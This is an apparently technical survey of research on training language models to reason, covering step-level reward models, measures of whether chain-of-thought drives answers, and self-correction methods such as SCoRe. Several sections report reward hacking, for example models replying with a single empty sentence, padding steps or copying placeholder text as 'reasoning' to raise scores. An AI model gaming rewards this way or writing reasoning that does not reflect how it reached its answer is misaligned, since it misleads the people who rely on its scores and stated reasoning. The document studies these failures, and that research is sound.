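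Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a scorer than ranking, because it trains the model that writes the solutions to get high scores. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, using an open step scorer as the only source of reward. With a scorer from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With a scorer from Qwen, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to respond only with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

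The Qwen scorer checks for mistakes and rates a solution by its worst step, and a sentence with no mathematics has no mistakes to find. Lightman and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem early in their labelling, when some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable but unhelpful steps.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork scorer had rewarded by rephrasing the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing cut it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from wording. The rest may not reflect better reasoning either, since accuracy barely changed. The test conditions were harsh, though, because the model could solve almost none of the problems, which left little correct reasoning to reinforce, and there was no final-answer check.

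In *ScalePRM* (2025), models also learned to append unrelated, already solved problems to their solutions, until the researchers imposed strict rules on format. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the models wrote more and more steps. Padding can raise the average. For example, a solution with two wrong steps out of ten scores 0.8, and adding ten trivial correct steps raises that to 0.9. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained to write critiques began repeating the same one, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

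*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos. With a fixed weight on the process reward, 44.1% of the model's attempts were cut short, compared with 0.3% under outcome reward alone. The process reward favoured inspection and reflection, and the model apparently did so much of both that it ran out of turns. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 made this less common.

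Other remedies limit the scorer's influence or try to make it stricter. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a method for programming tasks that makes the process reward depend on the results of running the program. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) trains the scorer to rate correct steps above incorrect ones in direct comparisons. It argues that undeserved high scores do more harm than undeserved low ones because they teach the model the mistake, while low scores mainly slow the search for a solution. On this evidence, learned step scorers are useful for choosing among solutions but unsafe as the only reward.

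### Measuring whether the reasoning matters

Even a perfect step scorer would assess only the text a model writes, and the model's answer might already have been determined before it wrote any of that text. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues) proposes two measures to detect this.

For causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens and make the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that it gives the same answer as before, and p_T the probability with all T tokens in place. Then

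causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1.

For sufficiency, they delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without:

sufficiency = 1 if both attempts give the same answer, and 0 otherwise

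Suppose a model's reasoning on the baker problem consists of the four tokens "48 − 19 =", and its probability of answering 29 after each one is 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. The divergences from the final value are 1, 1, 0.31 and 0, so causal importance is 0.58. If the model were instead certain of 29 from the first token, causal importance would be 0. Sufficiency is 1 in both cases, because GPT-4o-mini can subtract 19 from 48 without seeing the question. If the reasoning were "take away the rolls sold", sufficiency would be 0, because the numbers are missing.

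In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks, one task at a time, from a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short hardly affected the answer. By the end of training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, a Llama model's reasoning consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the placeholder in its instructions.

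Reasoning seems to have been unnecessary on such tasks. Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models scored about 5 percentage points higher on average than the models trained with reasoning. Where either measure was high, the models trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points. This threshold is approximate, since both also rose on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, where accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose there from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

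Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to do a little SFT before RLVR, using reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini and leaving the final answers out of the training target. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. The figures below are approximate values at the end of RLVR.

| Examples of reasoning | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
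| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets.

The second remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = correctness + α × sufficiency, or correctness + β × causal importance

Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, while accuracy stayed about the same. To check that models weren't just copying the question into their reasoning, Yu and colleagues removed paraphrases of the question before measuring sufficiency, and the gains remained. But at their preferred setting of α = 1, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning gets the same reward as a right answer with insufficient reasoning.

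### Four ways to connect reasoning and answer

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) viewed RLVR more favourably in *Correlation or Causation*. They replaced a model's reasoning with random reasoning and checked whether its accuracy fell. In a separate test, they added the hint "I think the answer is w" to the question, where w was wrong. Combining the two results gives four types of causal structure.

| Type | Random reasoning changes the answer | The hint changes the answer | Fu and colleagues' interpretation |
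|---|---|---|---|
| I. Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer |
| II. Common cause | No | Yes | The reasoning explains an answer already chosen |
| III. Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of reasoning and explaining |
| IV. Isolation | No | No | The model has memorised the answer |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training combined RLVR with other methods, writes a long stretch of thinking followed by a shorter set of steps. Fu and colleagues replaced each separately. On the addition of nine-digit numbers, it behaved very differently from GPT-4:

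| Accuracy on addition | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Random steps | 99.4% | 27.8% |
| Random thinking | not applicable | 99.4% |
| Misleading hint | 82.6% | 97.8% |
| Type | II | III |

R1 misses the ideal type I here because the hint's effect, though only 1.8 points, was statistically significant. R1 was type I on the other five tasks. QwQ-32B, a Qwen model trained mainly with RLVR, was also type I on five of its six tasks, including addition, and type IV on the sixth, a set of logic questions. Three models that instead learned by imitating R1's reasoning, a form of SFT called distillation, were type I on half the tasks. Models without special reasoning training were type I on an average of 30% of tasks.

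Type I isn't always an advantage, however. R1 followed the nonsense and got most of the sums wrong, even though its own correct thinking was still in its context. GPT-4 answered correctly despite the nonsense. The interpretation of type IV is also doubtful. GPT-3.5 was classed as type IV on nine-digit addition in some tests, but it can't have memorised that many sums, so it presumably calculated them without relying on the written steps.

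Fu and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using mathematics word problems. The number of type I tasks rose from one to four out of six, because hints stopped having a significant effect on three more tasks. But the average effect of random reasoning, as a share of the largest possible effect, fell from 61.2% to 58.7%, so RLVR did not strengthen the link from reasoning to answer in this experiment. It did when training started from the base model, before instruction tuning. The effect of random reasoning then rose from an average of 41% across the six tasks before GRPO to 65% after it, mostly because the effect on addition jumped from 5% to 98%.

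The evidence on distillation is weaker because it comes from comparing finished models. A distilled 32-billion-parameter model was more accurate than an ordinary instruction-tuned model built on the same base (84% against 76%), but both were type I on three tasks. Fu and colleagues trained the same model on the same data by distillation and by RLVR in only one experiment, which measured how much irrelevant numbers in a problem lowered accuracy. The RLVR model lost less accuracy, but they did not report either model's causal structure.

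### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups used GRPO on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, so the model can't explain the difference between those experiments. The tasks are a more likely cause. Yu and colleagues trained and tested on the same puzzle in each experiment, and the model could learn to answer many of these puzzles without reasoning first. Fu and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on mathematics, arithmetic and logic. Yu and colleagues also found that RLVR made reasoning more important on hard mathematics problems.

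The studies also use different interventions, so they could both be right about the same model. Suppose a model can tell from the question that the answer is 29, but copies whatever number its reasoning ends with. Cutting the reasoning short doesn't change the answer, so the reasoning's causal importance is close to zero. Replacing the reasoning with "60 − 19 = 41" changes the answer to 41, which Fu and colleagues would count as a strong effect.

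An experiment to reconcile these findings would start from the same model and training problems, and compare GRPO, GRPO without reasoning, and distillation at points where they had reached similar accuracy. Researchers would then apply truncation, replacement and hints to the same set of solutions, on both puzzles and mathematics.

### Penalising an answer that does not change

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, train directly for dependence on the reasoning. At each training step, the model writes reasoning T for a question X. A small editing model then makes a damaging change, such as swapping a plus for a minus, to produce T′. If a verifier agrees that the original was valid and the edited version is not, training minimises

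L = L_task − λ · KL( P(Y given T, X) ‖ P(Y given T′, X) )

L_task is the ordinary loss on the right answer Y. Subtracting the Kullback–Leibler divergence rewards the model for changing its answer probabilities when the reasoning is damaged. The weight λ was typically 0.5.

In one of their examples, the line "20 − 8 = 12" becomes "20 + 8 = 12". An ordinary model still answers 12, whereas the trained model answers 28. The main measure, sensitivity, is the share of correctly answered questions on which damage to the reasoning changes the answer. These are the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

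| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| Process reward model | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| Counterfactual sensitivity | 80.5% | 85.1% |

The process reward model also raised sensitivity, but by less than half as much. The new method's gains were similar on logic problems and on questions that combine several documents. They were smaller on biomedical questions (39 points) and on open questions that required looking up sources (17 points).

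A model can game this objective by learning which edits to expect. With a fixed set of operator swaps, sensitivity on GSM8K reached only 71.3%, and Akter and colleagues rate that version as vulnerable to gaming. With the learned editor, much of the effect carried over to types of edit that had not appeared in training, where sensitivity was 64–76%.

However, both the loss and the measure count any change of answer, so a model that replied 500 to "20 + 8 = 12" would score as well as one that replied 28. A more informative measure would count how often the new answer is the one the edited reasoning implies. The objective also teaches a model to follow a broken step, which could make it worse at recovering from its own errors.

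### Rewarding causal coherence

In *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculate how much the probability of the reasoning would change if the numbers that represent the question inside the model shifted slightly. They use the same method, which doesn't require editing the text, to measure the effect of the reasoning on the answer and the direct effect of the question on the answer.

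These raw sensitivities are easy to inflate. When the researchers used them as a reward, the model's responses grew until they approached the limit of 2,048 tokens. To prevent this, they shuffle the tokens of the question or reasoning, which destroys the meaning but keeps the length and vocabulary, and measure the sensitivities again. They then subtract the patterns that survive shuffling. Each cleaned link gets a score S between 0 and 1, and the reward combines the three with a score r for the answer:

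R = (0.7 r^p + 0.1 S₁^p + 0.1 S₂^p + 0.1 S₃^p)^(1/p), with p = 0.2

A low p makes it harder for a high score on one part to compensate for a low score on another. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks after training with GRPO.

| Model | Before training | Answer score only | With coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 39.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.3% | 52.0% | 54.3% |
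| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.2% | 42.2% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.2% | 31.2% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.6% | 43.8% | 49.4% |

The gains are consistent, but the baseline is weak. The answer score r measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer, and training on it alone barely helped most of the models. There is no comparison with standard RLVR. When the researchers replaced r with a right-or-wrong verdict from another model, the Llama-3-8B average was 43.0%, no better than before training. The method is also fragile, since leaving out any one of the three links dropped that model's average to between 28% and 32%.

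The link scores also may not measure how strong each link is. Each score is the share of the total sensitivity that lies in the strongest direction, so an answer that barely depended on the reasoning could still score close to 1 if that dependence was concentrated in one direction. The reward also favours a direct link from question to answer, whereas in Fu and colleagues' ideal type the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that correct answers had higher scores on all three links, but they did not test whether replacing the reasoning changed the trained model's answers.

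### Do these rewards change more than the text?

Rewards like these might change how reasoning looks without changing how a model finds its answers. Sufficiency is the most exposed to this problem, because GPT-4o-mini sees only the text. A model could settle on 29 immediately, write out "48 − 19 =" just to satisfy the verifier, and earn full marks. Another concern is that longer reasoning went with higher scores on both measures in one of Yu and colleagues' models, with correlations of 0.7 for causal importance and 0.59 for sufficiency.

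The objection is weaker against causal importance and counterfactual sensitivity, because both test what the model does when its reasoning is changed. If damaging the text reliably changes the answer, even with kinds of damage not seen in training, then the answer depends on the text. But a model could acquire that dependence late in the process, by working out the answer as before and then learning to answer according to whatever it has written.

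When Yu and colleagues gave models examples of good reasoning before RLVR, accuracy on the eight puzzles rose along with both measures, which suggests that the written steps were helping the models solve the puzzles. When they rewarded the measures directly, accuracy stayed the same, and Akter and colleagues' method lowered it slightly. We would expect those results if the models had learned to make their answers follow the written steps without solving the problems differently, but the results don't prove it.

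Even when a model's answer depends on its reasoning, that reasoning can be a shortcut, such as subtracting because the problem says "left". A human labeller could mark that step as wrong, but none of the rewards for making the answer depend on the reasoning would penalise it.

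## Training a model to revise its own answers

A model whose answer depends on its written steps will carry an early mistake through to the end unless it corrects it. Several methods directly train models to make such corrections. Most focus on intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises its answer without outside feedback.

### Asking a model to reconsider

By 2023, several teams had reported that language models improved their answers when asked to review them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on checking each answer against the correct one. The earlier experiments had stopped the review as soon as the two matched, so the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. With this check, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense rose from 75.8% to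 89.7%. Without it, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of review. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy without the check fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after a second. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their answers were right. Other researchers have tackled this weakness by training critics.

A review also uses computation that could go into writing more answers. When copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's work, nine responses per problem gave 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K, while taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that Self-Refine and Reflexion, two well-known ways of prompting a model to revise, also did worse than repeated sampling when using the same number of tokens.

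Outside feedback can make revision more effective. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), models saw the error messages from their failed programs. Repairing those programs worked at least as well as starting again in three of four cases, and used fewer tokens in all four.

Newer models are also better at revising their answers without feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that prompting models to review their answers raised accuracy on every benchmark when results were pooled across models. Reviews changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong on SAT questions, but up to 13.25% on two much harder benchmarks. The paper compared reviewed answers with single unreviewed answers, so it doesn't show that a review is the best use of the extra computation.

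### Measuring a revision

If a model attempts every problem twice, its two accuracies are related by

second accuracy = first accuracy + wrong-to-right changes − right-to-wrong changes

with each term a share of all problems. The net change alone can mislead. A model that fixes 10% of the answers and spoils another 10% has a net change of zero, and so does a model that copies out its first answer every time.

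### Why imitating corrections failed

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to teach correction by supervised fine-tuning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, then told it that its solution might contain an error. They gave the same instruction whether the solution was right or wrong.

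The researchers built two kinds of training data from the results. STaR kept the cases in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. Paired fine-tuning matched a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes.

| Training | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
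|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired fine-tuning | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The best of these methods gained 1.8 points from revision, mostly because the model spoiled fewer right answers. Kumar and colleagues found two causes.

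One problem was distribution shift. The training data contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed which mistakes the model made. As paired fine-tuning went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own.

The other problem was that the fine-tuned models often repeated their first answer with few or no edits. Reinforcement learning removes the first problem, because the model practises on its own current mistakes, but it did not remove this one. When the researchers rewarded correct second answers, accuracy rose on both first and second answers, but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by repeating a correct first answer as by correcting a wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues described this kind of tie between solutions, and here training produced the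 solution that involves no correction.

The same thing has since happened in other settings. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart. Under one training scheme, the model repeated its first output in 63% of cases, and revision improved the score by an average of 0.05%.

### SCoRe: two stages and a bonus

Kumar and colleagues' solution, called SCoRe, trains in two stages. Stage 1 rewards only the second answer and holds the first one in place:

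maximise the average of r₂ − β₂ · KL(first answers now ‖ first answers of the original model)

Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Kullback–Leibler term penalises any drift in the first answers, so the model can increase its reward only by learning to revise.

Stage 2 rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

maximise the average of r₁ + r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

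A weaker penalty for drift applies to both answers. With α = 10, the value used in the experiments, the rewards are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 + 10 × 0 = 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 + 10 × (−1) = −10 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 + 10 × 0 = 1 |

The update credits each answer only with its own reward. If it credited the first answer with the total reward, a wrong answer followed by a right one would score 11 and two right answers would score only 2, so training would favour getting the first answer wrong.

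A right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one, whatever the first answer was, so the bonus does not favour changing an answer over keeping it. Averaged over many attempts, the bonus has the same effect as counting the second answer 11 times as heavily. Kumar and colleagues describe it as a reward for progress, but their experiments don't compare it with giving the second answer more weight.

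For programming, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of problems and tested it on another, HumanEval.

| Test | Method | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| | Self-Refine (prompting) | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval | No training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
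| | Self-Refine (prompting) | 53.7% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| | Paired fine-tuning | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

The paper's main result on MATH is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that improvement, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The model trained with SCoRe had fewer wrong answers to fix, however, and it fixed 14.5% of them, compared with about 10% before training. On the 500 test problems, it fixed 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones.

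The HumanEval results are better evidence that the model learned to repair its answers, because the share of problems fixed nearly doubled while first-attempt accuracy barely changed. Paired fine-tuning did almost as well as SCoRe at repairing programs written by another model (59.8% against 60.6%), but its accuracy fell 1.8 points when it revised its own, as the distribution-shift explanation predicts.

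Removing parts of SCoRe gave these results on MATH:

| Version | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without stage 1 | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in stage 2 | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

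Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains the model on single answers, reached 61.8% on the first attempt. SCoRe's 64.4% is only 2.6 points higher, and SCoRe is a more complex method that has the model write two answers instead of one.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the second attempt is worth the extra compute. With 32 solutions per problem, choosing the most common of 32 separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points. The comparison matches the number of solutions but not the total compute, since a model has to read its first answer to revise it. This reading takes more compute for models with long chains of thought. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) had to test SCoRe's method with a doubled token budget, and rewrites often still ran out of tokens.

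SCoRe's training covered only two attempts at an answer. When the model was given ten, its accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off. Newer work still compares against SCoRe; for example, *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) retrained it on two base models.

### Putting mistakes and repairs in the training text

A model could also learn to correct a mistake as soon as it makes one, without writing a second answer. Ordinary text contains few examples of this because people usually delete their mistakes before publishing. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of adding such examples to the training text.

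A program generated word problems about linked quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio at a school, with step-by-step solutions. All calculations used remainders after division by 23, which kept the arithmetic easy. The most common reasoning mistake in problems like these is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on, so the program could create a realistic mistake by naming a quantity that could not yet be calculated. It followed each mistake with a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step.

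The researchers trained small models from scratch on text with different rates of inserted mistakes. They used the same number of tokens for each model, so a higher rate of mistakes meant fewer training problems. Training problems took up to 15 operations, and the results below are for test problems that took 23.

| Chance of a mistake before each step | Accuracy, question at the end | Accuracy, question at the start |
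|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 78.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 94.5% |

The models did not learn to make mistakes often. When trained with a 20% mistake rate, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, because a correct step was always more likely than a mistaken one. Leaving the mistaken words out of the training loss made little difference. Extra computation probably does not explain the gains, since training used equal numbers of tokens and each retry adds only a few words to a solution.

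Getting a model to correct its mistakes was much harder than detecting them. In models trained only on correct solutions, a simple classifier reading the model's internal state could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, but it caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. When a program used such a classifier to make the model redo suspect steps, accuracy on the hardest problems in one set rose only from 78% to 80%.

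Ye and colleagues then took a model trained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on text with a 20% rate of mistakes. They used LoRA, a common method that saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed.

| Training | Average accuracy over all test sets |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8% |
| Correct solutions, then LoRA on mistakes and repairs | 85.2–92.9% |
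| Correct solutions, then full fine-tuning on mistakes and repairs | 96.9% |
| Mistakes and repairs from the start | 96.2% |

Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as many tokens as the original training. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend including corrections in the training data from the start. Their result applies to models that had never been trained on corrections, but current models have usually trained on a lot of reasoning text in which a solver backtracks.

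It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from repair. In another version, the program inserted the name of a randomly chosen later step as the "mistake", even though that step was sometimes ready to be calculated. Accuracy still rose from 77.7% to 91.0%. Ye and colleagues suggest that this text teaches a model not to skip steps, so the text would help the model prevent mistakes as well as repair them. Blocking the "go back" marker during the test would help separate the two effects.

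### Self-Fix Step-DPO: preferring a repair to carrying on

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) fine-tunes models to correct individual steps in their reasoning. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

The first stage uses an earlier method, Step-DPO. After a series of correct steps, the model learns to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. The second stage, Self-Fix Step-DPO, starts after a wrong step. Suppose a solution to the baker problem already contains "48 − 19 = 31". The preferred continuation c is "Wait, there is a mistake. 48 − 19 = 29", and the rejected continuation w is "So 31 rolls are left". Training minimises

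−log σ( β · [ log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(w) / π₀(w)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, given everything written so far, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the repair becomes more likely and the continued error less likely. A variant adds an explanation of the mistake, written by GPT-4o, before the corrected step.

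The second stage used 8,416 pairs. The table gives the average gain across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, calculated from the paper's results. The last two tests are a Chinese university entrance exam and a set of undergraduate science problems.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | Entrance exam | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | 0.9 points | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
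| Self-Fix Step-DPO with explanations | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The improvement over Step-DPO is small on the two large test sets. It is bigger on the science set, which has only 272 problems. The second stage also depends on the first. One Qwen2 model scored 53.1% on MATH when trained on repairs alone, below the 53.9% it scored with neither stage.

These results don't show how much of the gain comes from correction. The paper reports final accuracy but not how often models changed right answers to wrong ones. It defines its "self-correction rate" as the share of correct final answers among solutions that contain a correction, but discusses the rate as if it measured how often models correct themselves. By that definition, Llama 3.1's corrections became less successful after training. The rate fell from 37.0% to 28.8%, even though the model's accuracy rose slightly.

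The comparisons also do not control for the number of tokens each model generates. Each model writes one solution per problem, but a solution with repairs can be longer and so use more computation. All seven models learned from the same stored mistakes, so the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found could apply here.

### Reflective Recovery: continuing from failed attempts

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, made training data from each model's own failures. A model attempts each of about 3,000 mathematics problems eight times. A program cuts every failed attempt in half, and the model writes five new continuations from that point. The program keeps the continuations that reach the right answer. Fine-tuning then minimises

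−Σ log P(ỹ_j given the problem, the failed half and ỹ_1, …, ỹ_{j−1})

where ỹ_j is a token of the new continuation. The failed half stays in the model's context but does not count towards the loss, so training doesn't reinforce it.

The baseline was fine-tuning on attempts that had been correct from the start. Each method used 6,000 examples and models that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. AIME is a mathematics competition, Minerva is a set of quantitative problems, and LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark.

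| Model | Training | AIME 2025 | Minerva | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 30.0% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| | Correct attempts | 34.7% | 46.7% | 35.0% |
| | Reflective Recovery | 37.5% | 47.8% | 36.5% |
| 14B | None | 40.0% | 43.8% | 48.3% |
| | Correct attempts | 43.3% | 47.4% | 53.1% |
| | Reflective Recovery | 45.3% | 50.7% | 55.3% |

The gains over the baseline are consistent but modest, and they may have causes other than learning to recover from mistakes. The procedure does not check whether the first half of a failed attempt contains an error. If the model went wrong only later, the example just shows it completing a sound solution. The recovery data also come only from problems that the model failed at least once, whereas the baseline data can include problems it always solves, so the recovery data are probably harder. A useful control would train on continuations from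 the first halves of successful attempts at the same problems.

Chen and colleagues also argue that imitation stops working as data increase and that their method, Reflective Recovery, avoids this "scaling collapse". On AIME 2025, the baseline fell from 35.3% with 8,000 examples to 30.0% with 10,000. Reflective Recovery also fell, from 40.0% to 33.3%, when its data came from a single round of recovery. It reached 43.3% with 10,000 examples only after they added a second round, with new continuations for cases the first round had failed to rescue.

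The trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on one set of tests, compared with 60 for the baseline. These counts do not show whether such phrases accompany real corrections. The comparison matches the number of training examples but does not control for computation at test time. Every method gets a single attempt of up to 32,768 tokens, but the methods may use different numbers of tokens within that limit.

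### Revising an internal state instead of text

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement*, a paper accepted for the ICLR conference in 2026, moved revision out of the written text altogether. They describe reasoning as a selection mechanism, a term from causal theory for a process that lets only some cases into the data. A completed sudoku, for instance, counts as a solution only if every row, column and block passes the rules. In their notation,

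p(x, y) = ∫ p(z) · p(x, y given z) · 1[S(z) = 1] dz

where x is the puzzle, y the solution, z the hidden rules and intermediate reasoning, and the last factor is 1 if the constraints hold and 0 otherwise. They argue that z is hard to find because it has many parts that depend on one another, so changing one entry in a sudoku forces changes elsewhere.

Their system, SR², is a small network trained for one kind of puzzle at a time. It repeatedly applies a single layer f to an internal state:

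- While reading the puzzle, it updates z ← f(z, x).
- It then refines the state without the puzzle, using z ← f(z, 0).

During training, the network converts its current state into a solution at regular intervals, and the objective adds up the errors of all these solutions. Training therefore pushes every solution, not only the last, towards the right answer.

Training used 1,000 puzzles for each of the first two tasks below. ARC-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. The main comparison is with the hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), another network that repeatedly updates an internal state.

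| Network | Parameters | Hard sudokus | Hard mazes | ARC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 27.3 million | 1.2% | 0% | 21.0% |
| HRM | 27.3 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% |
| SR² | 3.4 million | 66.6% | 93.7% | 44.3% |

SR² applies its one layer many times, so having fewer parameters does not mean it uses less computation. Deng and colleagues found that it solved about 2,070 sudokus per second, compared with 1,490 for HRM and 7,490 for a single-pass Transformer, so extra running time does not explain its lead over HRM. They also tested a version that read the puzzle at every update and had no separate refinement, which scored 53.1% on sudokus. According to the paper's description of the set-up, this version makes the same number of updates as SR², which would make it a good control for computation, but a later passage describes it differently.

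The results support this way of organising repeated updates for puzzles with strict rules. They don't test the causal account behind it, because SR² is trained to predict solutions from puzzles by ordinary supervised learning and has no explicit component that checks the rules. Deng and colleagues also found a limit similar to SCoRe's. Giving the trained network twice as many refinement rounds at test time as in training did not raise its accuracy.

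## Training a model to judge answers and find errors

To revise an answer well, a model needs to know whether it is wrong, and preferably where. Methods such as SCoRe train this judgement only indirectly, by rewarding accurate final answers. Other methods reward the judgement itself, and they train three different abilities. Suppose a model has written "48 − 19 = 31" for the baker problem:

- It could state how likely the answer is to be right, such as 60%.
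- It could give a verdict that the answer is wrong.
- It could find the flaw, which is that 48 − 19 equals 29.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. If it gets 60% of problems right and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. It might also correctly reject a long proof without being able to identify which step fails.

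### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing

Basic RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, so "I don't know" never has a higher expected reward than guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for these benchmarks encourages confident guesses.

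Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

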